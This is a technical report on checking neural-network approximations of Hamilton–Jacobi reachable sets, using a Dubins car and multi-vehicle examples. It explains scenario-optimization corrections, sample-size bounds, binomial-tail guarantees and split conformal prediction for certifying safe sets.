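# Certifying neural reachable sets: worst-case Lipschitz bounds and scenario-based probabilistic correction

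## What does a neural reachability solver compute, and how can it be wrong?

In control theory, reachability analysis determines the starting conditions from which a controller can keep a machine safe or bring it to a goal. Engineers have applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and automatic landing. The Hamilton–Jacobi method finds these conditions by solving a partial differential equation, traditionally on a grid of points. In *DeepReach* (2020), Bansal and Tomlin instead trained a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. Such a network can handle systems with nine or ten variables, far too many for a grid, but it makes errors, including classifying some states as safe when failure is unavoidable.

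### A car and a disc

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, illustrate the problem with a Dubins car, an idealised vehicle that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its *state* $x$ consists of a position $(p_x, p_y)$ and a heading $\theta$. Its *control* $u$ is the turning rate, anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1 radians per second. The *dynamics*, written $\dot x = f(x,u)$, are the rule by which the state changes:

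$$\dot p_x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = u,$$

with $v = 0.6$ m/s. The car must stay out of a disc of radius $R = 0.25$ m around the origin. The states inside that disc form the *target set*, a name that fits better when the vehicle wants to get there, as a rocket does with a landing pad. In the landing case the inequalities below flip.

The car's turning radius is at least $\rho = 0.6/1.1 \approx 0.545$ m, so if it starts too close to the disc and is heading toward it, it will collide even when turning as sharply as it can. These starting states and the disc itself make up the *backward reachable tube* (BRT), the set of all states from which the car enters the target set within the time horizon $T$, whatever the control does. All other states form the *safe set*.

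To compute the tube, let $l(x) = \sqrt{p_x^2+p_y^2} - R$, the distance to the edge of the disc, which is zero or negative exactly on the target set. For a given way of steering, let $J$ be the smallest value of $l$ along the resulting trajectory. The *value function* is the best $J$ that any steering can achieve:

$$V(x,t) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

For a car pointing straight at the centre of the disc from distance $d$, the best move is to turn as sharply as possible to either side. This gives $V = \sqrt{d^2+\rho^2} - \rho - R$, provided the horizon is long enough to include the closest approach. With $T = 1$ s, a car starting at 0.5 m has $V \approx -0.056$ and will enter the disc by about 6 cm, while a car starting at 0.7 m has $V \approx 0.092$ and clears it by about 9 cm. $V$ is zero at about 0.58 m (author's own arithmetic from the published parameters).

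So $V(x,0) > 0$ means safe and $V(x,0) \le 0$ means inside the tube. For a car alone, this follows directly from the definition. Many problems add a disturbance, such as wind or a pursuing aircraft, which minimises what the control maximises, and the equivalence then needs extra conditions. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalence when the obstacle includes its own edge and the velocities available to the disturbance form a convex set (any mixture of two allowed velocities is also allowed). In the paper's counterexample, the disturbance can push only at full strength, left or right, and the controller can avoid the obstacle from some states where $V$ is exactly zero but not from others.

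### The equation, term by term

The value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality,

$$\min\{\,D_tV + H,\;\; l - V\,\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

$$H(x,t) = \max_u \,\langle \nabla V(x,t),\, f(x,u)\rangle .$$

$D_tV$ is the rate at which the value changes with time when the state is held fixed. $\nabla V$ is the vector of slopes of $V$ along each state variable, and its inner product with $f$ is the rate at which the value changes because the car moves. The Hamiltonian $H$ is the largest value of this second rate over all steering choices, so $D_tV + H$ is the total rate of change of $V$ when the car steers to maximize it.

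The minimum is zero when neither entry is negative and at least one is zero. While the car's closest approach is still ahead, the best steering keeps $V$ constant, so the first entry is zero. When the car will get no closer, $V$ equals the current distance $l$, so the second entry is zero. At time $T$ no time remains, so $V$ equals $l$.

The same maximisation also gives the controller, which applies the $u$ that attains $H$ at each state. For the Dubins car, $u$ multiplies only the derivative of $V$ with respect to heading, so the optimal controller turns as sharply as possible towards whichever heading has the higher value. A human or automatic driver may use any control well inside the safe set, as long as this controller takes over at the boundary.

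### Why grids run out, and what DeepReach does instead

A grid solver stores $V$ at regularly spaced points, estimates the slopes from neighbouring points and steps backwards from $T$. This is now very fast in up to four dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute a three-variable tube 112 times a second on one workstation GPU, and a four-variable tube 61 times a second with 31 points along each axis. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 101 points per axis takes 4 MB in three dimensions, 42 GB in five, 4.2 TB in six and more than four exabytes in nine (calculated for this report, at four bytes per point). Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five variables. Attempts at seven used grids so coarse that numerical error quickly built up.

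DeepReach replaces the table of numbers with a network that takes a state and a time and outputs a learned value $\tilde V(x,t)$. The network has three hidden layers of 512 units. For the car that comes to about 528,000 parameters, and going from three state variables to nine adds only some 3,000 more (author's own arithmetic). No solved examples are needed for training, because the loss comes from the equation itself:

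$$\big|\tilde V(x,T) - l(x)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\Big|\min\{D_t\tilde V + \tilde H,\; l - \tilde V\}\Big| .$$

Here $\tilde H$ is the Hamiltonian computed from the slopes of $\tilde V$. The second term is the *residual*, the amount by which the learned function violates the equation at a given state and time. The first term applies only at the final time. It is needed because a useless solution, such as a constant lying below $l$ everywhere, can satisfy the variational inequality exactly.

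The residual and the controller both depend on the network's slopes, so the choice of activation function matters. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are piecewise constant and cannot follow fine detail. DeepReach uses sine activations, whose derivatives are also smooth waves. On a two-aircraft pursuit problem with a known solution, Bansal and Tomlin found that ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks had errors about ten times larger than the sine network's.

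Training starts with 10,000 iterations on the final time $T$ alone, where the right answer is $l$. Over the next 100,000 iterations, the range of sampled times gradually extends backwards from $T$, so that correct values near the end can propagate to earlier times. Each iteration uses about 65,000 random states. The three-variable problem took 16 hours on one GPU, and a nine-variable problem with three vehicles took 20. Bansal and Tomlin suggest that the value functions of many common robots have some simpler structure that a network can exploit, but they do not claim to have escaped exponential growth in general. Later variants build the final-time condition into the network's formula or add training labels from simulated trajectories, but the residual is still central to training.

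### A small average error is compatible with a bad state

Training reduces the average residual over random states, but the residual at any single state can still be large. For example, a residual of 1 at one state in ten thousand and zero elsewhere gives an average of 0.0001. In the pursuit problem, DeepReach reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$ against a grid solution, or a typical error of 0.01 in the units of $l$, but still put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary.

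For some related equations, the error can be arbitrarily large even when the residual is small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations from stochastic control and measured the residual by its average $p$-th power. They found an equation for which, whenever $p$ is at most a quarter of the number of state variables, some function has an arbitrarily small residual and an arbitrarily large error. The usual squared loss has $p = 2$, so the result applies when there are eight or more state variables (author's own arithmetic). These equations contain a noise term that the reachability inequality lacks, so the theorem doesn't prove that DeepReach has the same problem, but it suggests that it might.

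The worst-case residual is more informative than the average. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, shows that DeepReach's learned value converges to the true one everywhere if the largest residual goes to zero, assuming that the true value function is smooth. The car's value function $V$ is not smooth. It has a crease where the car points straight at the disc, because turning left and turning right are equally good there. Training can still target the largest error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, add the largest error in each batch to the average, because a low mean can coexist with regions of high loss, but this maximum covers only the states in the batch.

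### Optimistic and conservative errors

A *conservative error* is a safe state that the learned value places inside the tube. It restricts the car's movement because the safety controller steps in unnecessarily. An *optimistic error* is a state with $\tilde V > 0$ from which the car nevertheless hits the disc under the *induced policy* $\tilde\pi$, the controller obtained from the slopes of $\tilde V$. Optimistic errors are the dangerous kind because the safety controller either fails to step in when it should or steers badly when it does. They include states from which a perfect controller could have avoided the disc, since the car follows $\tilde\pi$ instead.

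DeepReach's loss takes the absolute value of the residual, so it does not favor conservative errors (safe states marked unsafe) over optimistic ones (unsafe states marked safe). *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared the network's labels with a grid solution of the pursuit problem. In three variables, DeepReach marked 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.59% of the safe ones as unsafe. In six variables, those rates were 1.23% and 0.32%. *ConDR* also tested the three-variable network as a safety filter, starting only from states known to be safe, against a pursuer that always steered straight at the evader. The pursuer caught the evader in 4.6% of runs, compared with 17.8% without any filter. *ConDR*'s own network, trained with an asymmetric loss, cut the optimistic errors in six variables to 0.06% but doubled the conservative ones. Some optimistic errors therefore remain,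 and in nine dimensions there is no grid solution to count them against.

Optimistic errors can also cluster where the physics does not explain them. Lin and Bansal stopped training one Dubins-car network early, after 8,000 epochs, and its safety violations clustered near heading $\theta = \pi$. The disc looks the same from every direction, so no heading is harder than another. The most likely cause is that the network receives heading as a number whose range ends at $\pi$, so nearly identical headings on either side of $\pi$ have very different input values. A second network, trained for 100,000 epochs and built to treat heading as periodic, was slightly conservative. Because the training length and the treatment of heading both changed, the comparison does not show which of them helped.

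### What a simulation proves

There is a way to test a state without knowing $V$. Start the car there, let the induced policy steer until time $T$, and record the smallest $l$ along the way. This *rollout cost* $J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0)$ can never exceed $V(x,0)$, because $V$ is the best result over all ways of steering and the induced policy is one of them:

$$J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0) \le V(x,0).$$

If the simulated car stays clear, then $J_{\tilde\pi} > 0$, hence $V > 0$, and the state is safe. The simulation has found a steering that works. A crash proves much less. Suppose the network is so poor that its policy just drives straight on. For head-on starts and a one-second horizon (author's own arithmetic):

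| Distance from centre | True value $V$ | Rollout cost $J$, driving straight | Correct conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | −0.056 | −0.250 | crash; state is unsafe |
| 0.7 m | +0.092 | −0.150 | crash; state is safe with better steering |
| 0.9 m | +0.257 | +0.050 | no crash; state is safe |

Simulations alone cannot distinguish the top two rows. Treating every simulated crash as an unsafe state is therefore cautious, but a bad policy causes some safe states to be discarded.

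However, a successful rollout covers only one starting state, and the safe set contains infinitely many. Two ideas help extend results from tested states to untested ones. A *Lipschitz constant* $L$ bounds how much a function's output changes per unit change in its input. For example, moving the car 1 cm changes its distance to the disc by at most 1 cm, so $l$ has $L = 1$ with respect to position. An *independent random sample* is a set of states drawn from the same probability distribution, each without regard to the others, for instance by picking every position and heading uniformly from a fixed range.

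If a tested state succeeds, a Lipschitz certificate guarantees that every state within some radius of it also succeeds. These states form a certified ball, and a whole region is certified by covering it with such balls. A scenario-based method raises the level $\delta$ that $\tilde V$ must exceed until a fresh random sample contains no failures. It then bounds the unsafe fraction of the remaining set with high confidence.

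## How does sampling correct a learned set?

A learned safe set contains every state with $\tilde V > 0$, including some from which the car crashes. One repair is to keep only the states whose learned value exceeds a margin, called the *correction level* $\delta$. Lin and Bansal worked out how large $\delta$ has to be and how to estimate it from simulations, in the paper that uses the Dubins car as its running example (a 2022 preprint, published at the ICRA robotics conference in 2023).

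### The worst failure sets the level

Imagine simulating the induced policy from every state in the domain $X$ and collecting the states whose rollout fails, meaning $J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0) \le 0$. The correction level is the highest learned value in that collection:

$$\delta = \max_{x\in X}\{\tilde V(x,0) : J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0)\le 0\}.$$

Every state with $\tilde V(x,0) > \delta$ is then safe. If the rollout from such a state failed, the state would belong to the collection and its learned value would be at most $\delta$, which is a contradiction. So the rollout succeeds and $J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0) > 0$. Since $V$ is never smaller than $J_{\tilde\pi}$, $V(x,0) > 0$ as well. The induced policy itself keeps the car clear when it starts from any of these states, so the car doesn't need a better controller.

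Here are five invented states:

| State | Learned value $\tilde V$ | Rollout cost $J$ | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | +0.21 | yes |
| B | 0.12 | −0.03 | no |
| C | 0.05 | +0.04 | no |
| D | −0.02 | +0.01 | no |
| E | −0.15 | −0.22 | no |

B is the highest-ranked failure, so $\delta = 0.12$. The correction excludes C and D, even though their rollouts succeed, because B ranks above them. Any smaller margin would put B back in the safe set. Without B, $\delta$ would be −0.15 and the correction would *add* D to the safe set. A negative $\delta$ means that every failing state has a negative learned value, so the network's boundary at zero was conservative.

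The proof does not depend on how $\tilde V$ or the policy was obtained. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes this kind of check as treating the learned function and its policy as a black box and evaluating them by their rollouts. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the same correction to a different learned value function.

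### Finding the worst failure is the hard part

Computing $\delta$ exactly means maximising $\tilde V$ over the failing states. Both $\tilde V$ and $J_{\tilde\pi}$ are typically non-convex functions of the state, so a local search can stop at a local maximum. No formula identifies the failing states, and checking each state requires a simulation.

One failing state with a learned value of 0.2 proves that $\delta \ge 0.2$, but no finite number of successful rollouts proves that $\delta \le 0.2$, because some untested state may still fail at a higher value. If a search misses the failing state with the highest learned value, it returns a level that is too low and a set that still contains failures.

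Lin and Bansal settle for an estimate $\hat\delta$, together with a bound on how much of the corrected set can still fail. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta_0 = -\infty$, so that the candidate set is the whole domain.
2. Draw $N$ independent states uniformly from those with $\tilde V(x,0) > \delta_i$.
3. Simulate the induced policy from each of them.
4. If any rollout fails, raise the level to the highest learned value among the failures and go back to step 2 with new samples.
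5. If no rollout fails, stop and return the current level as $\hat\delta$. Give up after $M$ rounds.

Step 2 does not require a description of the candidate set's shape. The program draws states from the whole domain, evaluates the network at each one and discards those whose learned value is at or below the current level. This takes far less computation than a simulation unless the candidate set has become tiny. For a landing problem, the level starts at $+\infty$ and falls to the lowest learned value among the failures, and the corrected set consists of the states whose learned value is below that level.

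### How many samples are enough?

Two numbers describe the guarantee. The *violation rate* $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the unsafe share of the corrected set, for states drawn uniformly from that set (real journeys may start elsewhere). The *confidence parameter* $\beta$ is the probability, over the draw of the samples, that this bound is wrong. Lin and Bansal ask for

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

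samples in each round. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the logarithm is 36.84, so $N \ge 2000 \times 37.84$, which rounds up to 75,683.

The formula comes from *scenario optimization*, a technique for problems with infinitely many constraints. Finding $\delta$ is such a problem because it requires minimising a number $g$ subject to $g \ge \tilde V(x,0)$ for every failing state $x$. Scenario optimization imposes only the constraints from $N$ random states and bounds how often the unseen ones are violated. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives the sample size for a problem with $d$ unknowns as $(2/\varepsilon)(\ln(1/\beta)+d)$. Here the only unknown is $g$, so $d = 1$.

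Their theorem requires each constraint to be convex in the unknowns. For any fixed state, the constraint on $g$ is linear, and therefore convex, however complicated $\tilde V$ is as a function of $x$. The formula for $N$ does not include the number of state variables, so a nine-variable problem needs the same $N$ as a three-variable one.

For this problem a simpler argument gives a smaller number. Suppose that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the candidate set fails. Then a random state from it passes with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ independent states all pass with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To make a clean sample from such a bad set at most $\beta$ likely, choose $N$ so that

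$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))}.$$

With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, this takes 36,823 samples, less than half as many. Every truly unsafe state has a failed rollout, so the bound on failed rollouts also covers the truly unsafe states.

The two formulas do not conflict. Campi and colleagues also state a sharper condition, a sum of binomial terms, which for $d=1$ reduces to exactly $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$. The longer formula is a simplification of that sum that holds for any $d$, and simplifying introduces the factor of two. *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2015) later reduced the 2 to about 1.59, which would lower 75,683 to roughly 58,300 (this report's calculation).

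The table shows the samples per round under both formulas (author's own arithmetic):

| $\varepsilon$ | $\beta$ | Lin and Bansal's formula | Zero-failure bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-16}$ | 7,569 | 3,666 |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 29,632 | 13,809 |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-16}$ | 75,683 | 36,823 |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-16}$ | 756,828 | 368,396 |

The required number of samples grows only logarithmically in $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. Reducing that chance from one in a million to one in ten million billion multiplies the number of samples by less than three, whereas cutting the violation rate by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

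### Why one round is not enough

The scenario argument already applies to the first round, which draws $N$ states from the whole domain and takes the highest learned value among those that fail. Alamo and colleagues restate a 1997 theorem on this kind of sampled maximum. It implies that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the failing states with learned values above that maximum make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the *domain*.

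The user wants a bound on the failing share of the *corrected set*, which is smaller than the domain. If the corrected set keeps 40% of the domain, a failing share of 0.001 of the domain could be 0.0025 of the set. Sampling again inside the set measures this rate directly. An engineer could instead do a single round with a smaller $\varepsilon$ to allow for the shrinkage, since estimating the set's volume requires network evaluations but no simulations.

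### Stopping when the data look good

The published proof has a gap. Lin and Bansal apply the scenario theorem only to the last round, arguing that its samples are independent draws from the final set and that the level no longer changes. This would be valid if they had fixed in advance which round would be last, but the procedure stops when a round has no violations, which can happen by chance even if the set is bad. If every candidate set is bad and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 20 rounds is 88%.

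The repair is a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to go wrong. Before round $i$ begins, the earlier rounds have already fixed its candidate set, and its samples are new. If that set is bad, it passes with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Over at most $M$ rounds, the probability of ever accepting a bad set is therefore at most

$$M(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With Lin and Bansal's numbers, $0.999^{75{,}683}$ is about $1.3\times10^{-33}$. The loop could run for more than $10^{16}$ rounds before the total reached $\beta = 10^{-16}$, so the correction does not weaken the guarantee here. Their formula makes $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ smaller than $\beta^2/e^2$, so this holds for other values too, as long as the number of rounds $M$ is at most $e^2/\beta$. Even $\beta = 0.01$ allows 738 rounds (author's own derivation).

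Someone who uses the smaller zero-failure bound has no such slack and must replace $\beta$ by $\beta/M$. For ten rounds, this raises $N$ from 36,823 to 39,125. Alamo and colleagues remove the cap on the number of rounds by giving round $k$ its own fraction of $\beta$, with the fractions adding up to at most one. With fractions of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, the first round needs about 37,300 samples and the fourth about 40,100 (author's own arithmetic). Each round must still use new samples. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* analyses a related loop that alternates between solving a sampled problem and testing the solution on random samples. It calls the acceptance of a bad solution a "bad exit" and shows that enough test samples make its probability as small as desired.

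Lin and Bansal report that the loop takes three or four rounds, and they expect better networks to need fewer. However, the network's quality seems to matter little, based on a ranking argument (author's own derivation). The first round always finds failures because it samples the whole domain, which includes the disc. The second round continues the loop only if its highest-ranked failure ranks above the first round's. If the candidate set has barely shrunk, the two rounds are alike, so this happens with probability one half. The third round's highest-ranked failure must rank above both, which has probability one third, and so on. The expected number of rounds is then $1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \dots = e$, or about 2.7. If the first round discards most of the domain, later samples are denser near the top of the ranking and the expected number rises, but only to about 3.7.

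### What the corrections did in practice

Lin and Bansal used $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, $\beta = 10^{-16}$ and $N = 75{,}683$ throughout. For all but one correction, they report a test on a million new states from the corrected set.

| Problem | State variables | $\hat\delta$ | Learned safe set lost | Failures per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dubins car, avoid, undertrained | 3 | 0.3728 | not reported | 3 |
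| Dubins car, avoid, well trained | 3 | −0.0016 | 0% | 32 |
| Dubins car, reach | 3 | not reported | 10% | not reported |
| Three vehicles, avoid | 9 | not reported | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket landing, reach | 6 | not reported | not reported | 5 |

Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained the first network, training it for less than half an hour, to test whether the method could correct a poor solution. The method succeeded in four rounds, using about 303,000 simulations. In the slices they plot, the corrected tube covers the entire true tube computed by a grid solver, including the region near heading $\theta=\pi$ where the learned tube had been too small.

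The correction also covers much more. If the learned values are read as metres of clearance, it requires 37 cm of predicted clearance from a disc with a 25 cm radius. For a car pointing straight at the disc, the true boundary is 0.58 m from the centre, but the corrected set would exclude the car at any distance up to 1.03 m, even if the network were exactly right (author's own arithmetic, for a one-second horizon).

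For the well-trained network the correction was slightly negative, so the safe set grew. Lin and Bansal point out that $\hat\delta$ can therefore rank networks when no grid solution exists, which is useful for choosing training settings in high dimensions. But the ranking depends on each network's worst failures, so a network that is excellent almost everywhere can score badly.

All the measured failure rates are far below the permitted 1,000 per million, as the sample size would predict. After a round of 75,683 samples, the share of the sampled set that fails by lying above the new level averages about one in 75,683, or 13 per million (author's own arithmetic). The guarantee allows a much higher rate because it also has to cover extremely unlucky draws. The well-trained network's rate of 32 per million is on the high side and shows the luck in the stopping rule, since at that rate a round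 would average 2.4 failures and have none only about 9% of the time (author's own arithmetic).

In the nine-variable problem, three Dubins cars have to avoid each other, and the target set contains every state in which any two are within 0.25 m of each other. Lin and Bansal plotted the smallest distance between any two cars along the simulated trajectories. The plot shows collisions for trajectories from the learned safe set but none for those from the corrected set, although the million-state test found about five. The correction removed 26% of the learned set, which Lin and Bansal take as a sign that the learned value function is less accurate in higher dimensions.

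That's plausible, but the evidence is weak. The comparison involves one network per problem, and the problems differ in more than their number of variables. The car's set also lost 0% in one three-variable task and 10% in the other. Without a true solution to the nine-variable problem, nobody can tell how much of the missing 26% was unsafe and how much was safe but removed anyway.

The rocket's state has six variables: two for position, two for velocity, one for heading and one for rotation rate. The rocket has to reach a landing zone around the origin. Lin and Bansal drew 20 random starting states from the corrected set, and all 20 trajectories reached the zone.

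### One bad region shrinks the whole set

The correction raises the level by the same amount everywhere, and a single failure can set that amount. The undertrained Dubins network's tube was almost accurate away from the failures near $\theta = \pi$, but it still expanded by the full 0.3728.

The remedy is to divide the domain into regions and run the algorithm separately in each, so that an accurate region gets a small correction and an inaccurate one gets a large correction. If a region's correction were 0.01, the car pointing straight at the disc would need to be only 0.59 m away instead of 1.03 m (author's own arithmetic). But someone has to choose the regions, and in nine dimensions they can't find the errors by looking at a plot.

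Lin and Bansal simulated the induced policy from a million random states and trained a second, small network for about an hour to predict the resulting costs. They then sorted states into ten bins by predicted cost and ran the correction algorithm in each bin. They expected the states near $\theta = \pi$ to fall in the worst bin. The corrected safe set was 35% larger than with the uniform correction.

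The guarantee holds even if the second network is inaccurate, because the network only determines which states share a correction, and new simulations then test every bin. If it sorted states at random, each bin would contain some of the bad states and need a correction about as large as the uniform one. That would waste the simulations but would not make the set less safe. Drawing the bins after seeing the test failures and then reusing the same samples would break the guarantee.

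The ten guarantees also combine. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each corrected bin is unsafe, then at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all ten together is unsafe, because the overall share is a weighted average. The chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong is at most $10\beta$, or $10^{-15}$. Using ten bins requires more simulation. At the original sample size, they take 756,830 rollouts per round while all of them are still running, on top of the million used for training (author's own arithmetic).

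Lin and Bansal got the 35% gain on a network they had deliberately corrupted so that its errors were concentrated in one place, which is the most favourable case for binning. They did not try binning on the nine-variable problem, where the uniform correction shrank the safe set most. *From Global to Local* (2026) instead certifies a coarse region in advance, then uses scenario optimization to expand the safe set locally while the vehicle moves. In a simulated drone race, the ego drone used a locally certified region to overtake an opponent.

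Even with smaller regions, each correction still depends on the failure with the highest learned value. More simulation makes this worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare failure with a high learned value. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, acknowledge that adding samples to their original algorithm gives a stronger guarantee for a smaller set and can never recover volume at a fixed $\varepsilon$. Recovering volume requires a test that accepts a set even when a few of its sampled states fail.

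## What if some sampled states still fail?

Lin and Bansal give such a test in the same paper, presented at a 2024 conference on learning and control. The test takes any candidate safe set $S$, usually the states whose learned value exceeds some level $\delta$. It draws $N$ independent states from $S$, simulates the induced policy from each one and counts the failures, $k$. No number of failures disqualifies the set; a higher $k$ only raises the violation rate $\varepsilon$ that the engineer has to report.

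### The binomial-tail condition

For a chosen confidence parameter $\beta$, the reported $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\;\le\;\beta .$$

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the set fails. Then $\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$ is the probability that $i$ particular samples fail and the others pass, and $\binom{N}{i}$ is the number of ways to pick those $i$ samples. The sum is the probability of $k$ or fewer failures. The condition requires this probability to be at most $\beta$, so a set with failure share $\varepsilon$ would very rarely produce as few failures as the test found. The engineer reports the smallest $\varepsilon$ that meets this condition. With $k=0$, only one term remains and the condition becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$, the zero-failure bound from the previous section.

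This bound is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which statisticians have used since 1934 to estimate an unknown proportion from a count. To prove the bound, let $p$ be the fixed but unknown share of $S$ that fails, and let $k^*$ be the largest number such that a sample contains $k^*$ failures or fewer with probability below $\beta$. The bound is wrong if the reported $\varepsilon$ falls below $p$, which happens only when the sample contains $k^*$ failures or fewer. By the choice of $k^*$, this has probability below $\beta$.

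The proof holds for any $k$ the simulations produce, but $S$ must be fixed before sampling starts. An engineer who tests several levels $\delta$ and keeps one has to divide $\beta$ among all the levels tested, as with the repeated rounds of the earlier algorithm.

Testing the same set with more samples now improves the guarantee. Here are the bounds for three sample sizes when 2 in 10,000 rollouts fail and $\beta=10^{-16}$ (author's own arithmetic):

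| Samples $N$ | Failures $k$ | Reported $\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 20 | $8.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ |

The reported rate approaches the true one from above.

### A worked case with 731 failures

For the nine-variable problem with three cars, Lin and Bansal drew $N = 3{,}684{,}118$ states from one candidate set and found $k = 731$ failures, a rate of $1.98\times10^{-4}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies the condition is about $2.08\times10^{-4}$, so we can say with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

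The bound is only 5% above the observed rate because a count of 731 typically varies by about $\sqrt{731}\approx 27$ from sample to sample. Even at the much higher confidence of $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the same counts give $\varepsilon\approx2.65\times10^{-4}$, only about a third above the observed rate (author's own arithmetic).

The sample size is the smallest $N$ for which a sample without failures certifies $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ at $\beta = 10^{-16}$ (author's own arithmetic).

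### Trading safety for volume

With this many simulations, the earlier algorithm certified a set of volume 0.56 in the three-car problem, at a safety level of 99.999%. Lin and Bansal certified a set of volume 0.81 at 99.974% by allowing some sampled states to fail. The volume grew by 45%, while the share of the set allowed to be unsafe grew from 10 to 260 per million.

An average over the whole set does not show where the failures are. Each set contains the states where the same learned function exceeds a certain level, so the smaller set lies inside the larger one. The smaller set passed its test without a failure, so most of the failures probably lie in the added layer, which has a volume of 0.25. If that layer contains all the unsafe states that the guarantee permits, about one in 1,200 of its states is unsafe (author's own arithmetic). A vehicle that often starts in this layer is in more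 danger than one would expect from the figure of 99.974%.

Lin and Bansal also fixed the safety level at 99.968% and increased the number of simulations. The largest certifiable volume rose at first and then levelled off. The condition predicts this, since extra samples remove the statistical margin but not the network's real errors. The limit is the volume at which the true failure rate equals the permitted one.

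### Split conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal also derive the same guarantee from *split conformal prediction*, a machine-learning technique for putting error margins around a model's predictions. Suppose a network estimates the weight of parcels from photographs. Someone weighs 99 randomly chosen parcels that were not used in training and records the size of the network's error on each. These parcels are the *calibration set*, and the error sizes are the *nonconformity scores*.

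Suppose the largest error is 2 kg. The error on a new parcel is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds 2 kg with probability 1/100. The network's estimate plus or minus 2 kg therefore contains the true weight 99% of the time. If the engineer decides in advance to ignore the four largest errors, the margin shrinks to the fifth largest and the coverage drops to 95%. In general, if the engineer discards the top $k$ of $N$ scores, a new score exceeds the largest remaining score, $\hat q$, with probability $(k+1)/(N+1)$.

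That figure is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, and a particular one can do worse. The share of new cases that a given $\hat q$ covers is itself random, with distribution

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(N-k,\;k+1).$$

Beta distributions are distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. This one has mean $(N-k)/(N+1)$ and narrows as $N$ grows. For the parcels with $k=4$, the coverage averages 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points (author's own arithmetic).

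*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives this distribution for scores that vary continuously. The derivation replaces each score with its rank in the population, which is the share of cases with a lower score. These ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the rank of $\hat q$. The coverage falls below $1-\varepsilon$ exactly when at most $k$ of the $N$ ranks land in the top $\varepsilon$ of the interval. Each rank lands there with probability $\varepsilon$, so the probability of this event is the same binomial sum as before.

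Lin and Bansal apply this to reachability by using $-J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0)$ as the score, so a failed rollout scores zero or more. Discarding the $k$ failures leaves only negative scores, so $\hat q$ is negative and every state with a score of at most $\hat q$ is safe. They conclude that the safe share of $S$ follows $\text{Beta}(N-k,k+1)$.

### The same threshold as an optimization problem

The conformal threshold $\hat q$ also solves a scenario program with one unknown, $g$. The program minimises $g$ subject to $g\ge s_i$ for every sampled score $s_i$ except the $k$ largest, so its solution is the largest remaining score.

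Campi and Garatti proved a general theorem about such *sampling-and-discarding* in 2011. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, restate it for a problem with $d$ unknowns and $k$ discarded samples. The final solution must violate every discarded constraint, and the probability of a violation rate above $\varepsilon$ is then at most

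$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $d=1$, the factor in front equals one, leaving the familiar sum. With more unknowns, the factor can make the bound useless. For ten unknowns and 731 discarded samples, it is about $1.7\times10^{20}$ (author's own arithmetic). Romao and colleagues remove the factor by discarding samples in batches whose size is a multiple of $d$. This could help when fitting several correction levels jointly, but it doesn't help with a single level.

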